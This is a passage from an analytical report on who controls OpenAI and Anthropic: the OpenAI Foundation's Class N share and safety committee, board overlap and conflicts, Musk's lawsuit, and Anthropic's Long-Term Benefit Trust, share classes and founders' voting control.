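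In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the charity would pay for work in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun reviewing the plan that October, after news of it emerged, and she hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser to analyse it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits pressure from Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, for OpenAI's decision, announced in May 2025, to keep the charity in control.

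OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it calls a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. It also removed the cap on investors' profits, which some of them had made a condition of their funding. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee, compares the old structure, the abandoned plan and the outcome:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
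|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the business? | The charity | The company's board | The company's board |
| Can the charity appoint that board? | It managed the business itself | No | Yes |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| What is the charity's financial interest? | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly 9% to 19% | 26% at the outset, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

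The charity came out of the negotiations with far more power than OpenAI had first offered, but less than it had before. It no longer manages the business. It has also lost the right to govern AGI once OpenAI had built it, a right that OpenAI used to emphasise.

### What the OpenAI Class N share does

The Foundation controls the company through the OpenAI Class N share, which works much like the charity's Class B share in the Lantern Research example. (Anthropic's Class N stock is unrelated and carries no votes.) Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors as long as it holds this share. It can also remove them.

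The company's charter also lets other shareholders remove directors, as Not For Private Gain notes. They need two-thirds of the votes and cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation's ordinary shares count in this vote. If the Foundation held 22.5% of the votes and opposed a removal, holders of about 86% of the remaining votes would have to support the removal for it to pass. Investors could then remove up to three directors a year from a board of nine, perhaps because they thought them too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

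The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can do any of the following:

- change its mission, or anything else in the part of its charter that deals with public benefit
- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- agree to a sale of the company or of its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that can vote in elections of directors, with some exceptions, mainly for acquisitions
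- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N share

This list leaves out most business decisions. The Foundation has no general veto over new products, contracts for computing power or the choice of chief executive. It can replace the directors who make these decisions, but that is a slow and disruptive way to object to a single decision.

A separate contract requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever staff, research, models and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two cannot agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This access could matter a good deal, because a charity without access to the company's models would have to rely on the company's own account of them.

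### Safety and security decisions

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's charter replaces the usual balancing requirement with a rule that directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The rule sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. A director could vote to release a risky model because the revenue would pay for safety research, or because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. Both are arguments about the mission, and a court would struggle to tell a director who believed them from one who mainly wanted the revenue. The rule does prevent directors from openly accepting less safety for a higher return, which the ordinary balancing requirement would allow.

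The rule's scope is also unclear. The charter does not define safety and security decisions, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), a commentary by members of the campaign coalition EyesOnOpenAI. The memorandum specifies only that they include all decisions by the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and the company board's decisions on the same matters. Not For Private Gain criticises the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could easily conflict with the mission.

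The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can demand safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the information given to the company's directors, including any additional information about safety and security.

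Suppose OpenAI finishes a model that passes its internal tests, but the committee wants two more months to study whether criminals could use it for cyberattacks. The committee can halt the release. The company has agreed to give the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security matters, so it would breach a contract if it released the model anyway. If the company's directors released it for revenue, they would also breach the charter, and the Foundation could replace them. If the committee itself dropped its objection for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could take action against the Foundation's directors.

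Investors have no formal way to overrule the committee, but the Foundation's full board might be able to. The board gave the committee its powers by a resolution in September 2024, so it could presumably change them, although it must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change.

Not For Private Gain doubts that part-time directors can supervise a company with thousands of employees unless they have full-time staff and outside experts. It also asked OpenAI to publish the September 2024 resolution, since the public agreements do not fully define the committee's powers. The memorandum does not require the committee to be properly staffed, although *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the memorandum, says that it does. The Foundation could, however, use its right to free services to obtain the staff.

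### Which promises bind, and how

Some of these terms are in the company's charter, others are in contracts between the Foundation and the company, and the rest depend on agreements with the states.

| Term | What makes it binding | How it could change |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors, and its list of approvals | The company's charter | By an amendment that the Foundation approves; California gets 21 days' notice of any material reduction in the share's rights |
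| The mission, and the rule that only the mission counts on safety and security | The company's charter | By an amendment that the Foundation approves; California gets 21 days' notice of a change to the mission |
| The Safety and Security Committee's right of approval | A contract between the Foundation and the company | If both agree; California must promptly receive any material amendment |
| Free services for the Foundation | A contract between the Foundation and the company | The company cannot end it without the Foundation's written consent |
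| Two directors who serve only the Foundation, a majority of independent directors at the company, and annual public reports | Agreements with the attorneys general | In California, only if the attorney general and the Foundation both agree in writing |

The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, or to moving either organisation's headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to study these proposals at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement does not let the attorney general veto a proposal, so one who objected would have to go to court or persuade the Foundation to reconsider. Danish law gives the state more power over the Carlsberg Foundation, which needs a public authority's approval to amend its charter.

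Under the memorandum, disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta reserved all his other rights, and his decision not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information.

OpenAI must publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, and use it as a guide to carrying out the mission. This promise is weaker than it may sound because the document is separate from the company's legal charter. The OpenAI Charter commits the company to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain welcomes the renewed commitment but argues that it would bind the company only if it were in the legal charter.

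### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation's powers are only useful if its directors are willing to use them against the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the Foundation had 11 directors in October 2026, and nine of them also sat on the company's board. The other two were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the directors who approved Ought's sale of Elicit. Christiano joined on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second director who served only the Foundation. David Vélez and Robin Vince, finance executives who joined in July, sit on both boards.

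Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so when the Foundation considers whether to replace the company's directors, those nine are judging themselves and their colleagues. In Hansmann and Thomsen's study of Danish companies, a foundation earned a point for independence if it shared no more than two directors with its company.

The attorneys general anticipated this conflict. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on the duties they owe to each, and most of the company's directors must be independent of its management. Overlap also has a benefit, because directors who attend the company's meetings will know more about its plans than outsiders would. Training can help directors notice a conflict, but it does not remove the conflict. The agreements require two directors who serve only the Foundation. They could have required six, which would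 be a majority of the present board.

Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint and remove them will give the charity very little control and will mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the charity as a defence against a takeover by Musk. The same share can both give the charity control and defend against a takeover, so the motive matters less than who sits on the Foundation's board.

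### Could the Foundation give up control?

OpenAI's Class N share is safer than Giant Food's $10 share, which gave its holder the deciding seat on the board but which any four of the company's five directors could cancel. The memorandum leaves the decision to give up the Class N share to the Foundation's board, though it does not forbid the board to give it up.

Without the share, the Foundation would lose its power to appoint directors and approve certain decisions. The mission and the safety rule would remain in the company's charter at first, but the company's board and shareholders could then remove them without the Foundation's consent. The 21-day rule might not apply to that amendment, since it covers only changes the Foundation consents to. An attorney general's best opportunity to intervene would be before the Foundation gave up the share, because giving it up would presumably count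 as a change of control and so require notice.

Charity law also limits what the directors can do. They owe duties to the mission and to the public, so they would need a good reason to surrender control and could not give it away to investors. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". This is a real safeguard, but it depends on future attorneys general having the time and the will to fight one of the richest companies in their states.

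Bracy points out that the Foundation could also sell its ordinary shares and keep the Class N share. It would still appoint the board, but investors could remove directors more easily. They would need two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, whereas now they need 86% of the other shareholders' votes if the Foundation opposes the removal.

### Directors' outside interests

Several directors have financial interests in companies that deal with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* gives these examples, drawing partly on evidence from Musk's lawsuit:

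- OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras.
- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, which has discussed selling power to OpenAI.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, is also chief executive of Sierra, an OpenAI business partner.

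The review calls this a pattern of self-dealing. The examples show that some directors could gain personally from OpenAI's choice of suppliers and partners, but not that these directors negotiated the contracts, voted on them or obtained terms that were bad for OpenAI. A company can properly do business with a director's other company if the deal is fair and is approved by people with no stake in it.

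The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies, and only independent directors can sit on the company's audit, pay and nominations committees. But the company's board decides who is independent. Not For Private Gain warns that the board may define the term too generously, and calls for the attorneys general to check its decisions. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation into Altman's investments, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share offerings, to examine them.

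### Did OpenAI remove safety from its mission?

*OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of quietly dropping explicit references to safety from its mission during the restructuring. But the memorandum says that the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation is unchanged and that the company's mission must be identical. The Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI.

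Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI shortened the mission statement it uses elsewhere without amending the certificate. The certificate's wording matters more, because the directors' duties refer to it and the company cannot change it without the Foundation's approval. The shorter wording is still some evidence of what OpenAI's leaders want to emphasise. A director who thinks of the mission only as spreading the benefits of AI may see less reason to delay a release.

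Bonta replies to the critics that his office won enforceable concessions. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said they would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritised safety. Jennings likewise said that the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security". The agreements support this for decisions covered by the safety rule, but on other decisions the company's directors can weigh profit against the mission. Not For Private Gain seems about right in considering the restructuring contrary to the charity's mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan.

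The attorneys general have some continuing contact with OpenAI. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. California has also confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, according to Bracy.

### The Foundation's money

The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to its tax filing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) lists $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. These holdings make the Foundation the largest American charity by assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation.

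The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, roughly 0.025% of those holdings. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI completed the restructuring only two months before the end of the year and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly. Grants have since grown. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese article on the filing, reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million dollars. The Foundation has promised $25 billion in total for health and for making society more resilient to AI, but gave no timetable when it announced the commitment.

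The Foundation owned 26% of the company after the recapitalisation. By late 2026 its stake was about 22.5%, presumably because OpenAI had issued new shares to other investors. This dilution reduces the Foundation's claim on profits but does not affect the Class N share.

The rights to further shares are a warrant, which pays out if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the recapitalisation, so its value would have to reach roughly $5 trillion, or more if it issued new shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. The ordinary shares create a similar problem. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation could lose about $17 billion that it might otherwise have spent on medical research. Its directors would have to decide whether the delay was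 worth that much to the mission.

### Public charity or private foundation?

Bracy describes the Foundation as a 501(c)(3) organisation, the American tax category for charities. This category includes public charities, which normally have broad public support, and private foundations, which face the 20% limit on voting stock.

OpenAI's structure makes sense only if the Foundation is a public charity or qualifies for some exception. If it were an ordinary private foundation, its stake of about 22.5% would already exceed the limit on business holdings, even without counting the Class N share and any shares its insiders own. Unlike a public charity, it would also generally have to spend about 5% of its investment assets each year, or more than $8 billion on holdings of $167 billion.

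A public charity can lose that status if too little of its support comes from the public. The Foundation could face this problem if it came to depend on dividends from OpenAI, although the usual test does not count profits from selling shares. Having "Foundation" in its name does not affect whether it qualifies as a public charity.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He argued that he gave the money on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a non-profit, and that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning it into a business. He sued in federal court in August 2024, after withdrawing an earlier suit in state court. He sought about $134 billion, and the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he also wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status.

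OpenAI (2025) asked the court to end Musk's case before trial, arguing that he had no standing to sue and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw), and the trial began on 27 April 2026. Musk had dropped his fraud claims two days earlier, leaving his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

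OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, and that in 2017 he had himself wanted to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company under his control. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, one of the lawyers said the Foundation was probably the best-resourced non-profit in the world and that two attorneys general oversaw how it used its assets.

On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure.

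Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026. Unless he succeeds, the attorneys general remain best placed to enforce the charity's purpose. They have clear authority to do so and, unlike Musk, who owns a competing AI company, no commercial interest in the outcome.

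### The planned share offering

OpenAI has filed initial paperwork to list its shares on the stock market but has delayed the listing. In June 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. By December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it had expected.

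A listing would not by itself change the Foundation's power to appoint the board. Shareholders could sue over the balancing requirement much more easily, though, because at a valuation of $1.25 trillion the holding they need would fall from $25 billion of stock to $2 million. Some might want more attention to the mission, but others would probably want higher returns.

The new investors would be buying shares in a company whose directors they could not elect. A charity's committee could also hold back the company's products without considering investors' losses. Bracy wants the SEC to pause the offering, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI fully discloses these risks. The request comes from campaigners who want a stronger charity, but investors would also benefit from the disclosure. They would need to know how the Foundation decides what counts as a safety issue to estimate how often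 its committee might hold back a product.

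## Who controls Anthropic: its trust, its founders or its shareholders?

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq before OpenAI did. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its offering of 1.127 billion shares had closed. Like the buyers of OpenAI's shares, the buyers cannot choose the company's board. A purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven co-founders control the election of the other three and nearly every other shareholder vote. The founders can apparently also overrule the trust if the staff agree, so the rules for changing the trust matter as much as its current powers.

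### Why Anthropic created the trust

Anthropic is a Delaware PBC whose stated public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. When Anthropic described its trust in 2023, it largely agreed with critics of PBC law that the law lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public cannot bargain with a company over the harm it does them. Anthropic expected AI to affect outsiders on an unusual scale, through economic disruption, national security risks and possibly threats to humanity as a whole.

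Anthropic's solution was to add a shareholder with no interest in profit. It wrote an early version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its 2021 investment documents. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic redesigned it as a trust, with help from lawyers at Yale, Harvard and the firm Wilson Sonsini. When its Series C funding round closed, Anthropic created Class T stock, which only the trust may hold and which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic also gave investors in that round and later ones a board seat.

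The trust's share of the board grew in stages, as time passed and the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It phased in this power because it wanted time to correct an experimental design and thought a young company works best with few people to consult. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, so Anthropic kept its promise about a year early.

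For part of 2026, however, the directors elected by the trust were not a majority of those serving. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), points out that his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three elected by shareholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi). Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so the trustees' delay in filling the seat gave him the deciding vote.

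### The trustees and what they can do

The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, with the same purpose as Anthropic. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances the three interests that PBC law names. They are not supposed to have any financial interest in Anthropic.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now choose their own successors, as the boards of most industrial foundations do. Zinner reports that, according to the final share prospectus, the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees can renew terms indefinitely, but each term lasts only one year, so a trustee who falls out with the majority can lose the position within a year.

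Only one of the first five trustees remains. He is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists three others who were serving in October 2026:

- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
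- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October

The fifth position was vacant. Anthropic had announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a new trustee when the founding trustees Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson left, but he had also left by then. Another founding trustee, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

None of the four trustees sits on Anthropic's board, so they are more clearly separate from the company than the OpenAI Foundation's directors are from OpenAI. But they may find it hard to judge technical disputes. Anthropic describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields, yet the trustees made their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems a fair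 description of its present members. The rapid turnover probably adds to the difficulty, because Bernanke and Stubbs have had only a few months to learn about the company.

Class T stock entitles the trustees to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to question or replace the directors they elected.

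It is less clear whether the trustees can stop such an action directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. Anthropic's 2023 account mentions only a right to be notified. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the prospectus also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. These accounts are consistent if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects.

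A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, but Anthropic's trustees can't. If they thought a release unsafe, they could advise against it. If Anthropic's board went ahead anyway, the trustees could elect different directors, but the model might already be in use by then.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus, appeared on 26 October. It describes five classes of common stock.

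| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Does it carry rights to dividends and sale proceeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Matters that go to shareholders generally; all Class A shares together have 49.9% of this vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | The same general matters as Class A, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
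| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | The election and removal of a majority of the board | No |

Amazon and Google together held 28% of Anthropic after the offering, according to Zinner's figures, but they have no general vote. If either sells its Class N stock to an unaffiliated buyer, the stock generally converts into voting Class A stock.

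### The founders' share

Anthropic issued the new Class F share as part of its IPO. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve the arrangement. A company known as the Founder LLC holds the share. Popular AI reports that it belongs to Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Christopher Olah, and Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's stated reason is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters story reproduced in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

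The Class F share's 50.1% is fixed, so Anthropic can issue any amount of new Class A stock without weakening the founders' control. Lichtenberg reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the founders' Class A shares made up roughly 10% of the company before the offering. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this stock, which would not affect the Class F share.

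A donor can give stock to charity without giving up the votes. Two charities that own Anthropic stock have given Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote it, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

A majority of the founders who remain in the Founder LLC decides how to vote the Class F share. That takes four founders if all seven remain, but if only three remained, two people could cast 50.1% of the general vote. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share ends once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave.

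Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company, a status that excuses a company from some rules on independent directors. The prospectus warns that buyers of Class A stock therefore generally cannot affect the outcome of any shareholder vote. They can still sue over the balancing requirement, and they need only a small holding to do so now that the company is listed.

### Who decides three important matters?

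The trustees elect a director to one of the trust's four seats by voting the Class T share. Neither the founders nor the public takes part, and the founders cannot use their 50.1% to remove that director. But according to a diagram in Zinner's article, based on the final prospectus, one of the four seats has an additional approval requirement. If that approval must come from outside the trust, the trust can freely fill only three of the seven seats, which is not a majority.

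A merger needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders. If Anthropic's board has no vacancies, at least four directors must approve the deal. The directors whom the founders elect have at most three votes, so the founders need at least one director from the trust's side. If the board approves, the deal goes to a shareholder vote, which the founders can decide alone. The trust and the founders can therefore each stop a merger, but neither can force one through.

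The public would have a deciding vote on the merger only if the founders disagreed. If three founders supported the deal, three opposed it and one did not vote, the Class F votes would split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If 60% of the Class A votes favoured the deal, 60% of the Class F votes would too, and the merger would pass.

The same two steps apply if Anthropic wants to stop being a PBC. The founders already have enough votes to approve the change, but the directors the trust elects could refuse to propose it.

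Amending the trust's powers is more complicated, because some of the rules are in Anthropic's charter and others are in the trust agreement, which governs the trustees. The trust holds the only Class T share and so has its own class vote, so the founders cannot use an ordinary charter amendment to take away its seats without its consent. However, the trust's original design included another way to do this.

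### How shareholders could overrule the trust before the offering

In 2023 Anthropic expected the trustees to agree on most changes to the trust with either the board or the other shareholders. But "failsafe" provisions allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained board seats, because the company expected that it would need fewer corrections by then and that the stakes would be higher. Anthropic did not publish the percentages.

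Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic who collects AI companies' corporate documents, later obtained the charter. His *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reproduces a threshold for changes to the trust, which shareholders could reach in either of two ways:

- holders of 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the Series A preferred shares from the first major funding round, and 75% of the other voting preferred shares all agreed
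- holders of 85% of all the votes agreed, leaving out the trust's own

These thresholds were still in the charter in 2025 and would have been hard to reach. If the seven founders held equal stakes, any two could have blocked the first route, because the other five would have had only 71% of the founders' shares. Anyone with more than 15% of the votes could have blocked the second route. Amazon and Google could not have helped to reach either threshold, because neither held voting stock.

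According to a copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* on the forum LessWrong, changing the trust through the charter also required the support of 75% of the board, which meant four directors on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to support a charter change that weakened it.

But other rules in the charter limited the power of the trust's directors. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic added a clause covering matters listed in a confidential agreement with investors. On these matters, the board might need the consent of either the preferred shareholders' director or 61% of all directors. The trust's three directors out of five made up 60%, so they could have fallen short. The list could have included decisions as important as dismissing the chief executive, but outsiders could not check.

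Anthropic amended the charter again in September 2026, and loops found that the 61% clause was gone. The new version gave other shareholders no way to overrule the trust. They could convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. loops concluded that any override that existed must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

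The same charter mentioned a voting agreement, also unpublished, to which the trust was a party. Such an agreement could in principle have required the trustees to choose certain directors. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus. Rijo's list of the documents filed with it also includes a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement, but nothing called a voting agreement.

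### Which rules survived the offering?

The trust kept its four seats and the power to choose its own members, and Anthropic remained a PBC. The founders gained control of the general vote, and investors lost the seat reserved for them.

| Rule | Before the offering | Since the offering |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the trust elects | Four of seven | Four of seven, with an additional approval for one seat |
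| The other three directors | Ordinary shareholders elected two and preferred shareholders elected one | The general vote elects all three, and the founders have 50.1% of it |
| How trustees are chosen | Existing trustees elect them | Existing trustees elect them, after notice to a board committee |
| Who can overrule the trust | A supermajority of shareholders | The founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |

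The old thresholds could hardly have continued unchanged, because they counted the votes of preferred shares, which normally turn into ordinary shares when a company lists. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust through the Class F share if the employees join them, whereas previously they needed the early investors. This reading fits the prospectus's description of Class E as stock that votes only on certain limited matters.

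His summary does not give the size of the employee majority required, which matters a good deal. If half the votes were enough, the founders would only have to persuade the more sympathetic half of their workforce, whereas a requirement of 80% would let a fairly small group of worried researchers protect the trust.

Rijo reports that employees who go to work for a rival lose their Class E stock. Someone who resigned over safety and joined a competing laboratory would therefore have no vote in a later dispute about the trust.

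Employees probably know more about the company's models than any outside shareholder, and many may have joined because of the mission. But they also work for the managers whom the trust's directors supervise, and many own valuable stock. At the offer price of $83 a share, each founder's Class A holding was worth about $20 billion, and would still be worth about $4 billion after the promised gifts. The trust exists partly because people in this position might find a costly delay hard to accept, so it is a little odd to let them overrule the trust.

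### Does the override make the trust powerless?

John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, who helped to design the trust, defended it in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They described the supermajority rule as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees" and a protection for shareholders. There is a reasonable case for the rule, because the trustees choose their own successors, face no outside electorate and lose nothing if the company fails. Without it, nobody else could easily correct them if they made reckless or foolish decisions. Anthropic also admitted that the trust was an experiment, and new institutions are rarely right on the first attempt.

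Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* draws a different conclusion from the same provision. If shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, they might do so exactly when the trust opposed something profitable. He could not tell how likely this was because Anthropic had not published the percentages or the trust agreement.

He was also suspicious of a clause that lets the company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough, enforce the trust. That seems less worrying, because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue, so somebody else must be able to take the trustees to court if they break its rules. But the clause makes the trustees answerable to the company and its investors, while the public they are supposed to help cannot enforce the trust. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can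 enforce OpenAI's agreements with them, but no comparable agreement protects Anthropic's trust.

After reading the charter, Stein-Perlman was slightly reassured that it contained nothing worse, but he still thought the trust agreement held crucial answers. Given the documents published since then, "powerless" seems too strong. The trust elects four directors whom the founders cannot remove by an ordinary vote, and those directors can stop a merger. Amazon and Google, the outside shareholders with the most obvious commercial influence, have no votes they could use to overrule the trust.

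The founders are now the more serious concern. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as leaving them largely in charge of Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left. On paper this overstates their power a little, because three directors cannot outvote the trust's four. The board can also appoint and dismiss the chief executive, so if all four of the trust's directors thought Dario Amodei was taking unacceptable risks, they could presumably dismiss him against the other founders' wishes.

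Such a decision would probably not last. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, and pressure from employees and investors brought him back within five days. Anthropic's employees could also threaten to leave, but they and the founders would be able to formally overrule the trust as well. The trustees would know this when electing directors, so the override could make them more cautious about choosing someone who might confront the founders, even if nobody used it.

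Mowshowitz's account seems right in practice as long as the founders and most of the staff agree with each other. The trust has more influence if they are divided. A chief executive who had lost the confidence of the other founders, or of a large share of the researchers, could not count on an override and would find it very hard to resist the trust's four directors.

The trust's position should become stronger as founders leave. Once the Class F share ends, the Class A shareholders will control the general vote and elect three directors, while the trust, whose own share has no expiry date, will continue to elect four. But by then, outside investors may be the most likely to press the company for higher profits, and the trust would no longer have the founders' votes to help it resist them.

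### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a plan to put 5% of its shares into a fund that could donate to non-profits or otherwise support Anthropic's mission, according to Bilanz. Lichtenberg reports that the Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Anthropic Class N shares. At the offer price they were worth about $70 billion, a little over two-fifths of the value of the OpenAI Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025.

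The fund has very little control over Anthropic because its stock has no general vote. If it sells shares to pay for grants, those shares will generally convert to Class A stock and gain votes, but all Class A shares together will still have only 49.9% of the vote while the founders' share exists. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, owns a large part of OpenAI and appoints its board.

It is less clear who directs the money. Lichtenberg calls it Anthropic's own fund, which suggests that the company's board, or people it appoints, will choose what to support. The trust would then influence the grants only through the directors it elects. The power to support the mission "in other ways" is also broad, and might cover safety research at Anthropic itself, which would help the company as well as the public.

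The founders' pledges are separate from the fund and could eventually be larger. Four-fifths of their Class A stock was worth about $112 billion at the offer price. The fund already has its shares, while most of the founders' gifts are still promises. But a transfer protects a public purpose only if the company cannot reverse it. Danish founders cannot take back shares they give to a foundation, and the fund would need a similar rule to offer the same protection.

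## How does each structure affect access to capital?

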